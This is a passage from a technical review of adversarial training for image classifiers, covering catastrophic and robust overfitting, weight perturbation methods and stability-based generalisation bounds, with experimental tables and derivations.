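Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the variety explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). They trained a network with ten-step PGD but moved every finished perturbation to a corner of the box, so the network was never trained on a change smaller than ε. Its accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Variety is therefore unnecessary when the attack takes several steps to choose the corner.

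Their own explanation of the random start is that it shortens the perturbation. Let a be the step size divided by the budget, and N the number of pixel values. The root-mean-square length of the perturbation is then

ε√N · √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6)

An FGSM perturbation that starts from the original image always has length ε√N. The formula gives 82% and 89% of that length for the two random starts that worked in the table, and 100% for the one that failed. FGSM works better with shorter perturbations because its linear approximation is more accurate close to the original image.

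If length is what matters, a shorter step without a random start should work equally well. With early stopping, FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step of 8/255. The random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box. If the loss is linear in the box, the alignment is 1. If the gradients are unrelated, it is about 0. In an FGSM run with a budget of 8/255, the network collapsed around epoch 23:

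| On test images | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before catastrophic overfitting, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD. Afterwards, the loss gradients at two points in the same perturbation box were nearly perpendicular, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations pointed in unrelated directions.

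The same collapse happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The paper found no individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

They also proved that a wide single-layer network with random initial weights has an alignment of at least 0.5. This helps explain why FGSM training starts well, but it does not show when the alignment will fail.

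If loss of alignment causes the collapse, preserving alignment should prevent it. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty on misaligned gradients to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, but made FGSM training about three times slower. On CIFAR-10, it brought almost no benefit at budgets of 6/255 or less, because plain FGSM training did not collapse at those budgets.

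On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the version with a random start collapsed after three epochs, while the plain version did not. Shorter perturbations cannot explain this difference, although the experiment took too much compute to repeat with several random seeds.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that random starts mainly help a network recover once a collapse has begun. Its experiment used plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The network overfitted and recovered several times and ended up robust, so a collapse is reversible if the trainer catches it early.

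### Drifting weights, triggers and concentrated gradients

Curvature explains why FGSM stops working, but not why training lets the network become so curved. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, looked for the cause in the weights. In a standard FGSM run on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches together with their exponential moving average, which gives recent weights more influence than old ones. Within one 100-batch interval, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The network with the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

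Pan then evaluated the network at points along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. For the pairs saved after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness along this line, yet the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Minimising the loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust ones. But it does equally little to move them the other way, so the flatness of the loss better explains why training fails to undo the collapse than why the collapse happens.

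The remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a stronger single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the reset. With the reset enabled, none of four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as PGD training with averaged weights (50.49%). But three of the four never triggered a reset, so they provide little evidence about whether resetting works. Resetting did not work for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan had measured the drift, because the average eventually drifts there too.

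*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the idea behind label leaking. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a small pattern, or trigger, in the training data, and the network learns to respond to the trigger instead of the image. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations contain a faint trigger for each class and that a collapsed network has a separate pathway that responds to it.

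To test this, they added a term that lowers the training loss when perturbations differ from the running average for their class. The network was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255 and random starts. Without the term, the final network had 76.6% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD. With it, accuracy was 44.2% under FGSM and 34.0% under PGD, though only 14.8% under AutoAttack. They also fine-tuned collapsed networks on clean images, which restored some robustness until the collapse returned.

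The perturbations give mixed support to this account. They form a separate cluster for each class before the collapse, but the clusters overlap completely afterwards, so any trigger must be a weak component of the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues accept this and describe the collapse as a weak-trigger version of the problem.

A third account starts from the observation that the collapse is common under ℓ∞ budgets and rare under ℓ2 budgets. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, blame gradients that are concentrated in a few pixel values. They measure concentration by

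PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

which runs from 1, when a single entry of the gradient g is non-zero, to N, when all entries have the same size. The cosine of the angle between g and the FGSM perturbation is √(PR₁/N) if no entry is zero. Suppose that one of 3,072 entries is 1 and the rest are 0.001. Then PR₁ is about 17 and the angle is about 86 degrees, so FGSM spends almost all of its step on pixel values that hardly affect the loss.

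Mehouachi and Jabari trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks under ℓp budgets between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Low values of p prevented the collapse but gave less robustness, and values of 32 or more only delayed it. Their final method lowers p when the gradient is concentrated, and they report competitive robustness without added noise or penalties. But lowering p also shortens the perturbation. At p = 32 it can be at most 78% as long as an FGSM perturbation, so lowering p should also help if the collapse depends on perturbation length.

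*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to the fixed step size. When a collapsed network was attacked with FGSM steps of many sizes, its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. The network had learned to resist steps of about the size used in training, but had become less robust to smaller ones. SORA therefore chooses step sizes at random, from a range it adjusts according to how closely the gradients align. However, a fixed step size is not enough to cause the collapse, since fixed steps of 7/255 worked in the 2020 experiment.

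The order of events supports the local-linearity account of how the collapse begins. Teymourian and colleagues saw gradient alignment start to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD diverged. Pan saw the similarity between the directions of the training attack and PGD decline over 200–300 batches before robustness fell. Curvature, drift and triggers could all be parts of one process, in which the loss surface becomes curved, training does not correct the curvature, and the network finds an easier way to fit FGSM images. Shorter steps, aligned gradients and a penalty on class patterns all prevent the collapse, so preventing it is weak evidence for any particular cause.

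### A small gap in FGM error with no robustness

Catastrophic overfitting shows that a small generalisation gap under FGM does not guarantee robustness to PGD. After the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy on test images under FGSM was 86.7%. Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gap under FGSM was at most 13.3 points. A theorem that proved such a small gap would be correct, but PGD would still fool the network on every test image. The FGSM error on test images fell from 56.5% to 13.3% as the network lost its robustness, so tracking that error alone would have suggested that the network was improving.

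The gap under PGD would not reveal the problem either, because accuracy under PGD falls to zero on training images too.

A bound on the adversarial error, such as the 2023 theorem by Xiao and colleagues, gives no useful guarantee for a collapsed network, because the network's adversarial error on the training images is close to 100%. Testing with a weak attack can hide this high error. Pan found that three PGD steps of 2/255 left a collapsed network's accuracy at 86%, while ten-step PGD reduced it to nearly zero.

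### Robust overfitting and the learning rate

Robust overfitting is harder to notice, because a stronger attack on the training images does not reveal it. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry's group with a wide residual network and ten-step PGD. They trained for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though error on attacked training images kept falling. Error on clean test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%.

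They found the same pattern on four datasets under ℓ∞ attacks:

| Dataset | Budget | Lowest test error | Final test error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result came from further training of a published network, whose final error fluctuated by about 9 points. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the error rose less, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

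This overfitting can occur without a sudden drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues tried linear, cosine, cyclic and many-step schedules, and the error eventually rose with each of them. The smoother schedules also had a higher minimum error than the schedule with two sharp drops. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the error began to rise before the first drop. A low learning rate therefore seems to be enough to cause the overfitting, whether training starts with it or reaches it gradually or suddenly.

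Network size does not explain the rise either. Wider networks generally had lower test error under attack, but at every width the network at the end of training was clearly worse than the best checkpoint from the same run. Longer training and more weights both let a network fit its training data more closely, but they have opposite effects on its error on new images under attack.

FGSM training can lead to robust overfitting without collapsing. A step size of 7/255 prevented the collapse, but test error on CIFAR-10 still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Networks trained with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs also became slightly less robust on test images.

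### Early stopping and its competitors

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the epoch with the lowest error under attack. Choosing that epoch by test error leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for validation. For an 18-layer residual network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% at the best epoch.

Early stopping changed the ranking of training methods. With the same type of network and the same test attack, ordinary PGD training reached an error of 42.3% at its best epoch, lower than the published 43.4% for TRADES, which researchers had seen as a substantial improvement over PGD training. The published TRADES result also depended on early stopping, because its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end. They extend the conclusion to nearly all recent improvements on PGD training,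 but give a direct comparison only for TRADES.

They also tested other common remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network, each at its best setting:

| Method | Lowest test error | Final test error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early stopping with validation images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout (hides part of each image) | 46.7% | 48.8% |
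| Mixup (blends pairs of images) | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

At the end of training, none of the alternatives beat early stopping. Stronger penalties could prevent the rise in error, but the network then fit the training images so poorly that it was worse overall. Training with extra images produced by far the best result at any single epoch, which fits the idea that robust learning needs more data. But the error also fluctuated by about 4 points from epoch to epoch, so the benefit depended on when training stopped.

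### Perturbing the weights during training

Early stopping discards the second half of training, when the network learns to resist attacks on many more of its training images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) offers a way to keep training. An 18-layer residual network trained for 200 epochs had 84% accuracy on attacked training images and 43% on attacked test images. As this gap opened, the training loss also became more sensitive to changes in the weights. The proposed method, AWP, trains for low loss at the worst nearby weights:

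min over w of max over v of [ average adversarial loss at weights w + v ]

where in each layer the norm of v can be at most a fraction c of the norm of the weights. One update has four parts:

1. Compute PGD images for the current weights.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the average loss on those images, up to the limit set by c.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the moved weights.
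4. Undo the move, and use that gradient to update the original weights.

The two perturbations are computed in this order because each image gets its own input perturbation, while a single weight perturbation has to raise the loss of the whole batch. The extra steps lengthen training by about 8%.

With c = 0.005, AWP raised the best accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%. In separate runs with c = 0.01, it raised accuracy at the last epoch from 44.44% to 54.73%. AWP therefore helps mainly by preventing accuracy from falling late in training. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reaches the same conclusion, and also found that large weight perturbations reduce robustness because the network has to devote capacity to resisting them.

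The improvement persists under stronger attacks. For a wide residual network, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% with ordinary adversarial training, and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES.

Low sensitivity to the weights does not guarantee robustness. Of the methods compared in the 2020 paper, early stopping gave the least sensitive network and the smallest gap. It did not give the highest test accuracy, because the network had learned to resist attacks on only about 60% of the training images. Raising c to 0.02 also shrank the gap but lowered accuracy on both the training and test sets.

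*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* justifies its method, AWP, with a PAC-Bayes bound. One term in the bound is the average rise in adversarial loss when random noise disturbs the weights. AWP reduces the largest such rise, which is at least as big as the average. But the paper's experiments weaken this argument. Random noise hardly raised the loss of an ordinary adversarially trained network until it was about as large as the weights, so at the sizes AWP uses, the noise term cannot account for a gap of 41 points. Training with random perturbations of up to 0.3 times the size of the weights brought almost no improvement.

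The other term in the bound, the complexity term, is far too large. For p weights and random noise c times as large as the weights, the KL divergence is about p/(2c²). An 18-layer residual network has about 11 million weights, so with 50,000 training images the complexity term is over 8,000 at c = 0.005 and still about 42 at c = 1. AWP may have come from the bound, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

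### Why final norms do not explain the timing

A bound computed from the final weight norms and the sample size would be the same for any two runs that ended with the same weights, regardless of their learning rates or number of epochs. In the 200-epoch run, the gap grew from roughly 7 points just after the first learning-rate drop to 41 points at the end. The sample size cannot explain the timing of this growth, because it stayed at 50,000 throughout.

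One could instead compute the bound at every epoch. To explain the timing, the norms would have to grow relative to the margins just when test error begins to rise. Even this would only be a correlation, because a bound in the billions cannot rule out any generalisation gap at any epoch.

The perturbed images also change during training, and final norms do not measure this change. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, saved the network at many points in a PGD run and used each saved version to perturb the training and test images. They then trained a new network from scratch on each fixed set of perturbed images, with no further attack. On CIFAR-10, the new network's error on the matching test images rose from 3.6% to 23.9% between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, as robust overfitting set in. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low.

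The new networks had their own weights, so this difficulty must come from the perturbed images. Changing the strength of weight decay in the original run made the difficulty and the robust gap rise or fall together. However, both depend on the original network, so the experiment does not establish which one causes the other. Tian and Mao also found that the perturbations became smaller but more varied in direction during training, and they proved a bound that grows with this spread.

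Other explanations contradict each other. Tian and Mao point out that one attributes the overfitting to the network fitting examples with a large adversarial loss, and another to it fitting examples with a small one. In later generalisation bounds that account for the training process, part of the gap comes from the sign function in PGD's steps or from the curvature of the loss during training.

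## Stability bounds, 2021 to 2026

Stability bounds are based on how much the trained network would change if one of its training examples were replaced. They depend on the learning rate and the number of updates, unlike bounds based on final weight norms or sample size, so they could help explain why the robust generalisation gap grows during training.

### Swapping one example

Let A(S) be the network that a training algorithm A produces from a training set S of n examples, and let S′ be a copy of S with one example replaced. Write h(w, z) for the loss of weights w on an example z. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant ρ if, for every such pair S and S′ and every z,

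E[ h(A(S), z) − h(A(S′), z) ] ≤ ρ

where E averages over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order in which it draws examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, an algorithm that ignores its data has ρ = 0. An algorithm that memorises its training examples and gets everything else wrong has ρ = 1, because taking an example out of S raises the loss on that example from 0 to 1.

The expected generalisation gap is never larger than ρ. To see this, draw a fresh example zᵢ′ for each training example zᵢ, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ′ in place of zᵢ. Both examples come from the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves the expected training loss unchanged:

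E h(A(S), zᵢ) = E h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′)

The network A(S) never saw zᵢ′, so its expected loss on zᵢ′ is the expected loss on new data. Subtracting the training loss from it gives

expected gap = average over i of E[ h(A(S), zᵢ′) − h(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ′) ] ≤ ρ

Each bracket compares two networks on the same example, and their training sets differ in only one place.

This argument works for any loss, so h can be the adversarial loss or the loss under one attack. It bounds the gap averaged over possible training sets, a weaker guarantee than the high-probability ones that most earlier bounds give.

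### Two runs of stochastic gradient descent

In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) applied this idea to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one randomly drawn example at a time. Their bounds use the learning rate τ, the number of updates T, and L, the most the loss can change per unit change in the weights. The bounds also require the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β per unit change in the weights.

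For a convex loss, the proof runs SGD on S and on S′ with the same starting weights and the same random draws, and tracks the distance between the two sets of weights. With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD draws an example that S and S′ share. If τ is at most 1/β, this update cannot move the two runs further apart. With probability 1/n it draws the replaced example. The runs then follow two unrelated gradients, each at most L long, which adds at most 2τL to the distance. The expected distance after T updates is therefore at most 2τLT/n, and

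expected gap ≤ 2L²τT/n

The ratio T/n is the number of passes through the data. With L = 1 and τ = 0.001, 200 passes give a bound of 0.4 for any training-set size, so the bound shrinks as n grows only if T grows more slowly than n.

Without convexity, the parameters of two training runs can also move further apart on updates that use the same example. The known bounds stay moderate if the learning rate at update t is proportional to 1/t. Zhang, Wang and Arora point out in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (2024) that the bounds grow exponentially if the learning rate is constant.

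### How maximising creates kinks

The adversarial loss is usually not smooth, even when the ordinary loss is. One example is a model with one weight that predicts wx, with an input x = 1, a target of 1 and the squared loss (wx − 1)². An attacker can move x by up to 0.5. For w between 0 and 1, the worst input is 0.5, and for any other w it is 1.5. The worst input switches at w = 1, so the slope of the adversarial loss jumps there from −0.5 to 1.5. The slope also jumps at w = 0, from −3 to −1.

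Suppose two runs have reached w = 0.999 and w = 1.001, and the learning rate is 0.1. Under the ordinary loss, the next update reduces the distance between them from 0.002 to 0.0016. Under the adversarial loss, the two values cross, moving to about 1.049 and 0.851, and the distance grows about a hundredfold. Both runs used the same example for this update, so the growth doesn't come from the replaced example.

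Xing, Song and Cheng, in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), trace the problem to a more general source, near-zero input gradients, which also complicated the 2018 bound for FGM. When a network fits a training example almost perfectly, the input gradient is close to zero, and a tiny change in the weights can reverse the direction of the attack.

### Bounds that allow any kink

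Xing's group dropped the smoothness assumption entirely and applied an existing result on SGD for convex losses with kinks. The expected distance between the two runs is then at most of the order of

Lτ√T + LτT/n

The second term also appears in the bound for smooth losses, while the first comes from kinks in the loss. When both runs update on a shared example, convexity ensures that the difference between their gradients does not increase the distance between them to first order in τ, so the squared distance grows by at most 4τ²L² per update. After T such updates, the distance is at most 2τL√T, which does not depend on n.

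They also proved that the problem occurs for some losses by constructing a smooth, convex ordinary loss and a budget for which adversarial training by SGD separates the runs by at least a constant times (min(1, T/n)·τ√T + τT/n). Setting T = n² and τ = n^(−3/2) makes both terms of the upper bound small, but this is impractical because 50,000 images would require 50,000 passes through the data at a learning rate of about 9 × 10⁻⁸.

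They proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to the weights and inputs before computing each attack, so that training rarely lands on a kink. They proved that this helps for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, and for a two-layer ReLU network whose weights stay close to their starting values. Noise also helped in their experiments with deep networks.

A weakness of the upper bound is that it does not contain the perturbation budget ε, so it is the same for a budget of 16/255 as for one so small that adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training.

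### Approximate smoothness

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, corrected this by limiting the size of the kinks. Let C be the most that the gradient with respect to the weights can change per unit change in the input. The worst inputs for two sets of weights w and v both lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart. The gradients of the adversarial loss therefore satisfy

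‖∇h(w) − ∇h(v)‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖ + 2Cε

Xiao and colleagues call this approximate smoothness. The added constant allows the gradient to jump by at most 2Cε. In the one-weight example, C is 2 at w = 0 and ε is 0.5, so the limit is 2, which is the size of the jump from −3 to −1.

In the proof for two runs, an update on a shared example can now add up to 2τCε to the distance. For a convex loss this gives

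expected gap ≤ 2L(Cε + L/n)·τT

At ε = 0, this bound equals the one for ordinary training. For ε > 0, it has an additional term, 2LCετT, which does not shrink as the training set grows. A bound for non-convex losses with a decreasing learning rate has a similar term.

To turn this into advice about when to stop, Xiao and colleagues add a standard bound on how far SGD is from the lowest training loss. The sum is

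2LCετT + 2L²τT/n + D²/(τT) + L²τ

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The first two terms grow with T and the third shrinks. Take L = 1, D = 10, τ = 0.01 and n = 50,000. Without an attack, the sum is smallest after about 158,000 updates. With 2Cε = 0.1, it is smallest after about 3,200. The same analysis halves the bound on the gap if the final network uses the average of the weights from all updates.

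Experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN tested the predictions with a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. After robust overfitting began, test accuracy under attack fell faster for larger budgets, as the bound suggests. The match is only qualitative, because the networks were not convex and the value of C for them is unknown.

The bound tracks the measured gap much less closely under the usual schedule, which cuts the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. When the learning rate varies, the sum of the learning rates over all updates replaces τT. About 95% of that sum comes from the first 100 epochs, so the bound is almost flat afterwards, when the measured gap grows fastest.

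### When the extra term is necessary

If the number of updates is fixed, a simple argument gives a bound that shrinks with n and needs no smoothness at all. Two runs of SGD with the same random choices are identical until SGD draws the replaced example, and the chance that it ever does so in T updates is at most T/n. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

expected gap ≤ T/n

for every attack. The factor min(1, T/n) in the lower bound of Xing and colleagues reflects this. The lower bound of Xiao's group is proportional to Cετ√T + LτT/n and lacks that factor. They state it for SGD, but their proof updates the weights with the average gradient over the whole training set, so every update involves the replaced example.

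The bound T/n is useless after one pass over the training data, and adversarial training often makes 200 passes. Beyond the first pass, the extra terms can be necessary for some losses. But the lower bounds concern the distance between two sets of weights, and a large distance does not imply a large generalisation gap, because two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

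*Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) extended the approximate-smoothness bound to decentralised training, in which K agents each hold N examples and repeatedly average their weights with those of their neighbours. For convex losses, the total number of examples, KN, replaces n in the bound, but the term with ε does not depend on the number of agents. In a small logistic regression test with ten agents holding ten examples each, the generalisation gap grew with ε and T. The gap was smaller when all the agents were connected than when they worked alone, a difference the bound does not capture.

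### Data, shallow networks and free training

Uniform stability is measured on the worst possible pair of training sets, so its constant is the same for easy and hard data. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, average over training sets drawn from the data distribution. For convex losses and a single pass, their bound depends on the data through σ, which measures how much the gradient varies between examples, and r, the difference between the adversarial loss at the starting weights and the lowest achievable loss. Both appear only in terms divided by n, and the bound still contains the term with ετT. For non-convex losses, the bound also depends on the curvature of the loss at the starting weights, which suggests starting from a flat region with low adversarial loss.

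Wang and colleagues tested how the data distribution affects the robust gap by poisoning the training and test images of CIFAR-10, that is, subtly altering them to spoil training. They trained with a budget of 4/255. The most effective types of poisoning narrowed the robust gap, which is consistent with a data-dependent bound. On CIFAR-100, stronger poisoning narrowed the gap further but also lowered robust test accuracy.

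Zhang's group replaced the convexity assumption with a network that has one hidden layer of m units and a smooth activation, and trained only that layer's weights. If the network is wide enough, its adversarial training loss is almost convex, because any downward curvature is at most proportional to 1/√m. For gradient descent on the whole training set with exact attacks, they recover the rate τ√T + τT/n with no assumptions about the data distribution. If the attack falls short of the maximum loss by up to b, the bound gains a term proportional to √(bτT).

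The required width is

m ≥ H²B⁴τ²(T + 1)²

where H limits the curvature of the activation and B is the length of the longest input. With H = 1, B = 1, τ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the network needs about a million hidden units. If the inputs were as long as a typical CIFAR-10 image, about 28, it would need roughly 600 billion. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can also read the condition as a limit on T for a given width, and so as a form of early stopping.

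They remove the τ√T term by training on a smoothed loss called the Moreau envelope,

M(w) = min over u of [ adversarial training loss at u + ‖u − w‖²/(2μ) ]

This smooths out the kinks, for example by replacing |w| with w²/(2μ) wherever |w| is at most μ. The bound then has the same τT/n rate as for smooth losses, but each update requires solving a separate min-max problem.

The third approach in 2024 was to change how the attack and the training interact. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and others introduced in 2019 to save time, uses each batch k times in a row. Each backward pass produces the gradients for both the weights and the perturbation, and the method updates both at once. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, compared its stability with that of ordinary adversarial training, which finishes the attack before every weight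 update. With a learning rate of at most a/t at update t, their bounds grow as

ordinary: (T/n)^(λ/(λ+1)), with λ = βa

free: T^(λ′/(λ′+1))/n, with λ′ = βa·(1 + βa/k + αεβ/κ)^(k−1)

Here β measures smoothness in the weights and the perturbation together, and αε is the length of one attack step. If T grows in proportion to n, the ordinary bound stays constant and the free bound shrinks.

How fast the free bound shrinks depends on κ, a lower limit on the length of the input gradient, as in the 2018 theorems. If βa = 1, k = 4, T = n = 50,000 and αεβ/κ = 0.1, the free rate is about 0.04, compared with 1 for ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues found that gradient lengths stayed above a value on the order of 0.001 during free training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With κ = 0.001, β = 1 and attack steps of length 0.1, λ′ is about a million and the free rate is also practically 1.

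In their experiments, free training produced a considerably smaller generalisation gap than ordinary adversarial training over a similar number of updates, and a free version of TRADES improved on TRADES in the same way. The theorem may explain this, but it compares two upper bounds, either of which could be far above the true gap. Their bound for single-step training is comparable to the one for free training, yet single-step training can leave a network with no robustness to PGD. A favourable stability bound is therefore not by itself a reason to choose a training method.

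The table gives the rates without constant factors. Except where it says otherwise, they are bounds on the expected gap in adversarial loss.

| Source | Main assumptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues, ordinary training | Convex, smooth | L²τT/n |
| Xing and colleagues | Convex | L²τ√T + L²τT/n |
| Xiao and colleagues | Convex, approximately smooth | LCετT + L²τT/n |
| Hosseini and colleagues | The same, with K agents | LCετT + L²τT/(KN) |
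| Wang and colleagues | Convex, approximately smooth, one pass | LCετT + (σLτT + L√(LCε)·τT + L√(rτT))/n |
| Zhang and colleagues, distance between weights | Wide two-layer network, exact attack | τ√T + τT/n |
| The same, with the Moreau envelope | Wide two-layer network, exact minimiser | τT/n |
| Cheng and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training | Smooth in weights and inputs, learning rate a/t | (T/n)^(λ/(λ+1)) |
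| Cheng and colleagues, free training | The same, and input gradients longer than κ | T^(λ′/(λ′+1))/n |

### Expansiveness of the attack

Tian and Mao observed in 2025 that the approximate smoothness constant, 2Cε, is the same for the exact attack, for PGD and for an attack that picks points arbitrarily, because it depends only on the perturbed inputs staying within the budget. Their own bound also depends on how the attack responds to changes in the weights.

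These bounds distinguish the attack used in training, π, from the attack used to measure the loss on both training and new images, J. Most earlier theorems treat them as the same attack. The two can be the same here as well, or π can be PGD while J leaves the images unaltered. In that case, the generalisation gap is the difference between an adversarially trained network's ordinary loss on new images and on training images.

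The expansiveness of an attack J at a threshold c is

q_c(J) = the largest value of ‖J(x; w) − J(x; v)‖ / ‖w − v‖

over all examples x and all pairs of weights w and v more than c apart, where J(x; w) is the altered image that J returns for weights w. With c = 0 this would be an ordinary Lipschitz constant. For PGD with sign steps that constant is infinite, because an arbitrarily small change in the weights can flip a sign and move the image by a fixed amount. With c > 0 the ratio stays finite. An ℓ∞ box for N pixel values is 2ε√N across, so q_c can be at most 2ε√N/c.

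In the proof, two runs of training again start from the same weights and draw the same examples. An update on a shared example can separate them in two ways. The gradients differ because the weights differ, which multiplies the distance by up to 1 + τβ. They also differ because the attack returns two different images, which adds up to τC·q_c(π) to that factor. If the update uses the replaced example, it adds at most 2τL. For learning rates of at most 1/β, the expected distance Δ between the final weights satisfies

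Δ ≤ (2L/(nβ)) · Σ (2 + C·q_c(π)/β)ᵗ, summed over t from 0 to T

To get from the weights to the loss, let M be the most that the loss can change per unit change in the input. The main theorem is then

expected gap under J ≤ (L + M·q_c*(J))·Δ + M·P(c*)·2ε√N

with the upper limit above in place of Δ. The threshold c* is free to choose, and P(c*) is the probability that the two runs end less than c* apart. If J has a finite Lipschitz constant, one can set c* = 0, and the last term disappears. The rest is proportional to 1/n for fixed T.

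For PGD, the expansiveness depends on how much each step changes when the gradient changes. Suppose that a step moves the image by αG(g), where g is the input gradient, and that the direction function G changes by at most a per unit change in g. Suppose also that g changes by at most 1 per unit change in the weights or in the input. Then the expansiveness of K steps is at most (1 + αa)ᴷ − 1, and also at most 2ε√N/c. The base contains a 1 because each step starts where the previous one ended, which the 2018 proof for PGD did not account for. With α = 2/255 and ten steps, the first bound is about 0.08 for the raw gradient (a = 1), about 1.1 for tanh(10g) (a = 10), and about 9 × 10²⁸ for tanh(100,000g), which is nearly the sign function.

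### Why sign steps leave a constant

When J is PGD with sign steps, no finite Lipschitz constant exists, and c* has to be positive. If the two runs end more than c* apart, the expansiveness limits the distance between the perturbed images. If they end closer together, the proof assumes only that both images lie in the same box, so they can be 2ε√N apart. More data brings the two runs closer together, which makes the second case more likely. If no two runs can end more than R apart, the bound for large n approaches

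(1 − Δ/R) · M · 2ε√N

A smaller Δ makes this expression larger, so the bound gets worse as training becomes more stable. For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget ε of 8/255, 2ε√N is about 3.48. The limit then exceeds 1 when M is above 0.29 and Δ is small.

Tian and Mao say that this may reveal an intrinsic difficulty in generalising under PGD with sign steps, but they allow that the true gap may still vanish. It does vanish as n grows if the number of updates T is fixed. With probability at least 1 − T/n, the two runs never use the replaced example and end with identical weights, so the attack returns identical images. The proof nevertheless allows for the images to be 2ε√N apart in this case. Excluding this case removes the constant, and for a loss between 0 and 1 the gap is at most T/n even under sign steps.

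### Growth with the number of updates

The bound for smoother attacks shrinks as 1/n but grows exponentially with the number of updates, T. The base of the sum is at least 2, even for an attack with zero expansiveness, so the sum is at least 2^(T+1) − 1. Each additional update roughly doubles the bound, and the training set would have to double to offset it.

A cruder argument gives a better limit on Δ. The two runs are identical until SGD first draws the replaced example, and each update from then on adds at most 2τL to the distance between them. Averaging over the step at which that first draw occurs gives Δ ≤ τLT(T + 1)/n. This limit does not depend on smoothness or expansiveness. The table compares the two limits for 50,000 training images and τ = 1/β, in units of 2L/β. The middle column assumes zero expansiveness, the most favourable case.

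| Updates T | Limit from the theorem | Limit from the cruder argument |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.0011 |
| 15 | 1.3 | 0.0024 |
| 20 | 42 | 0.0042 |
| 100 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 0.10 |
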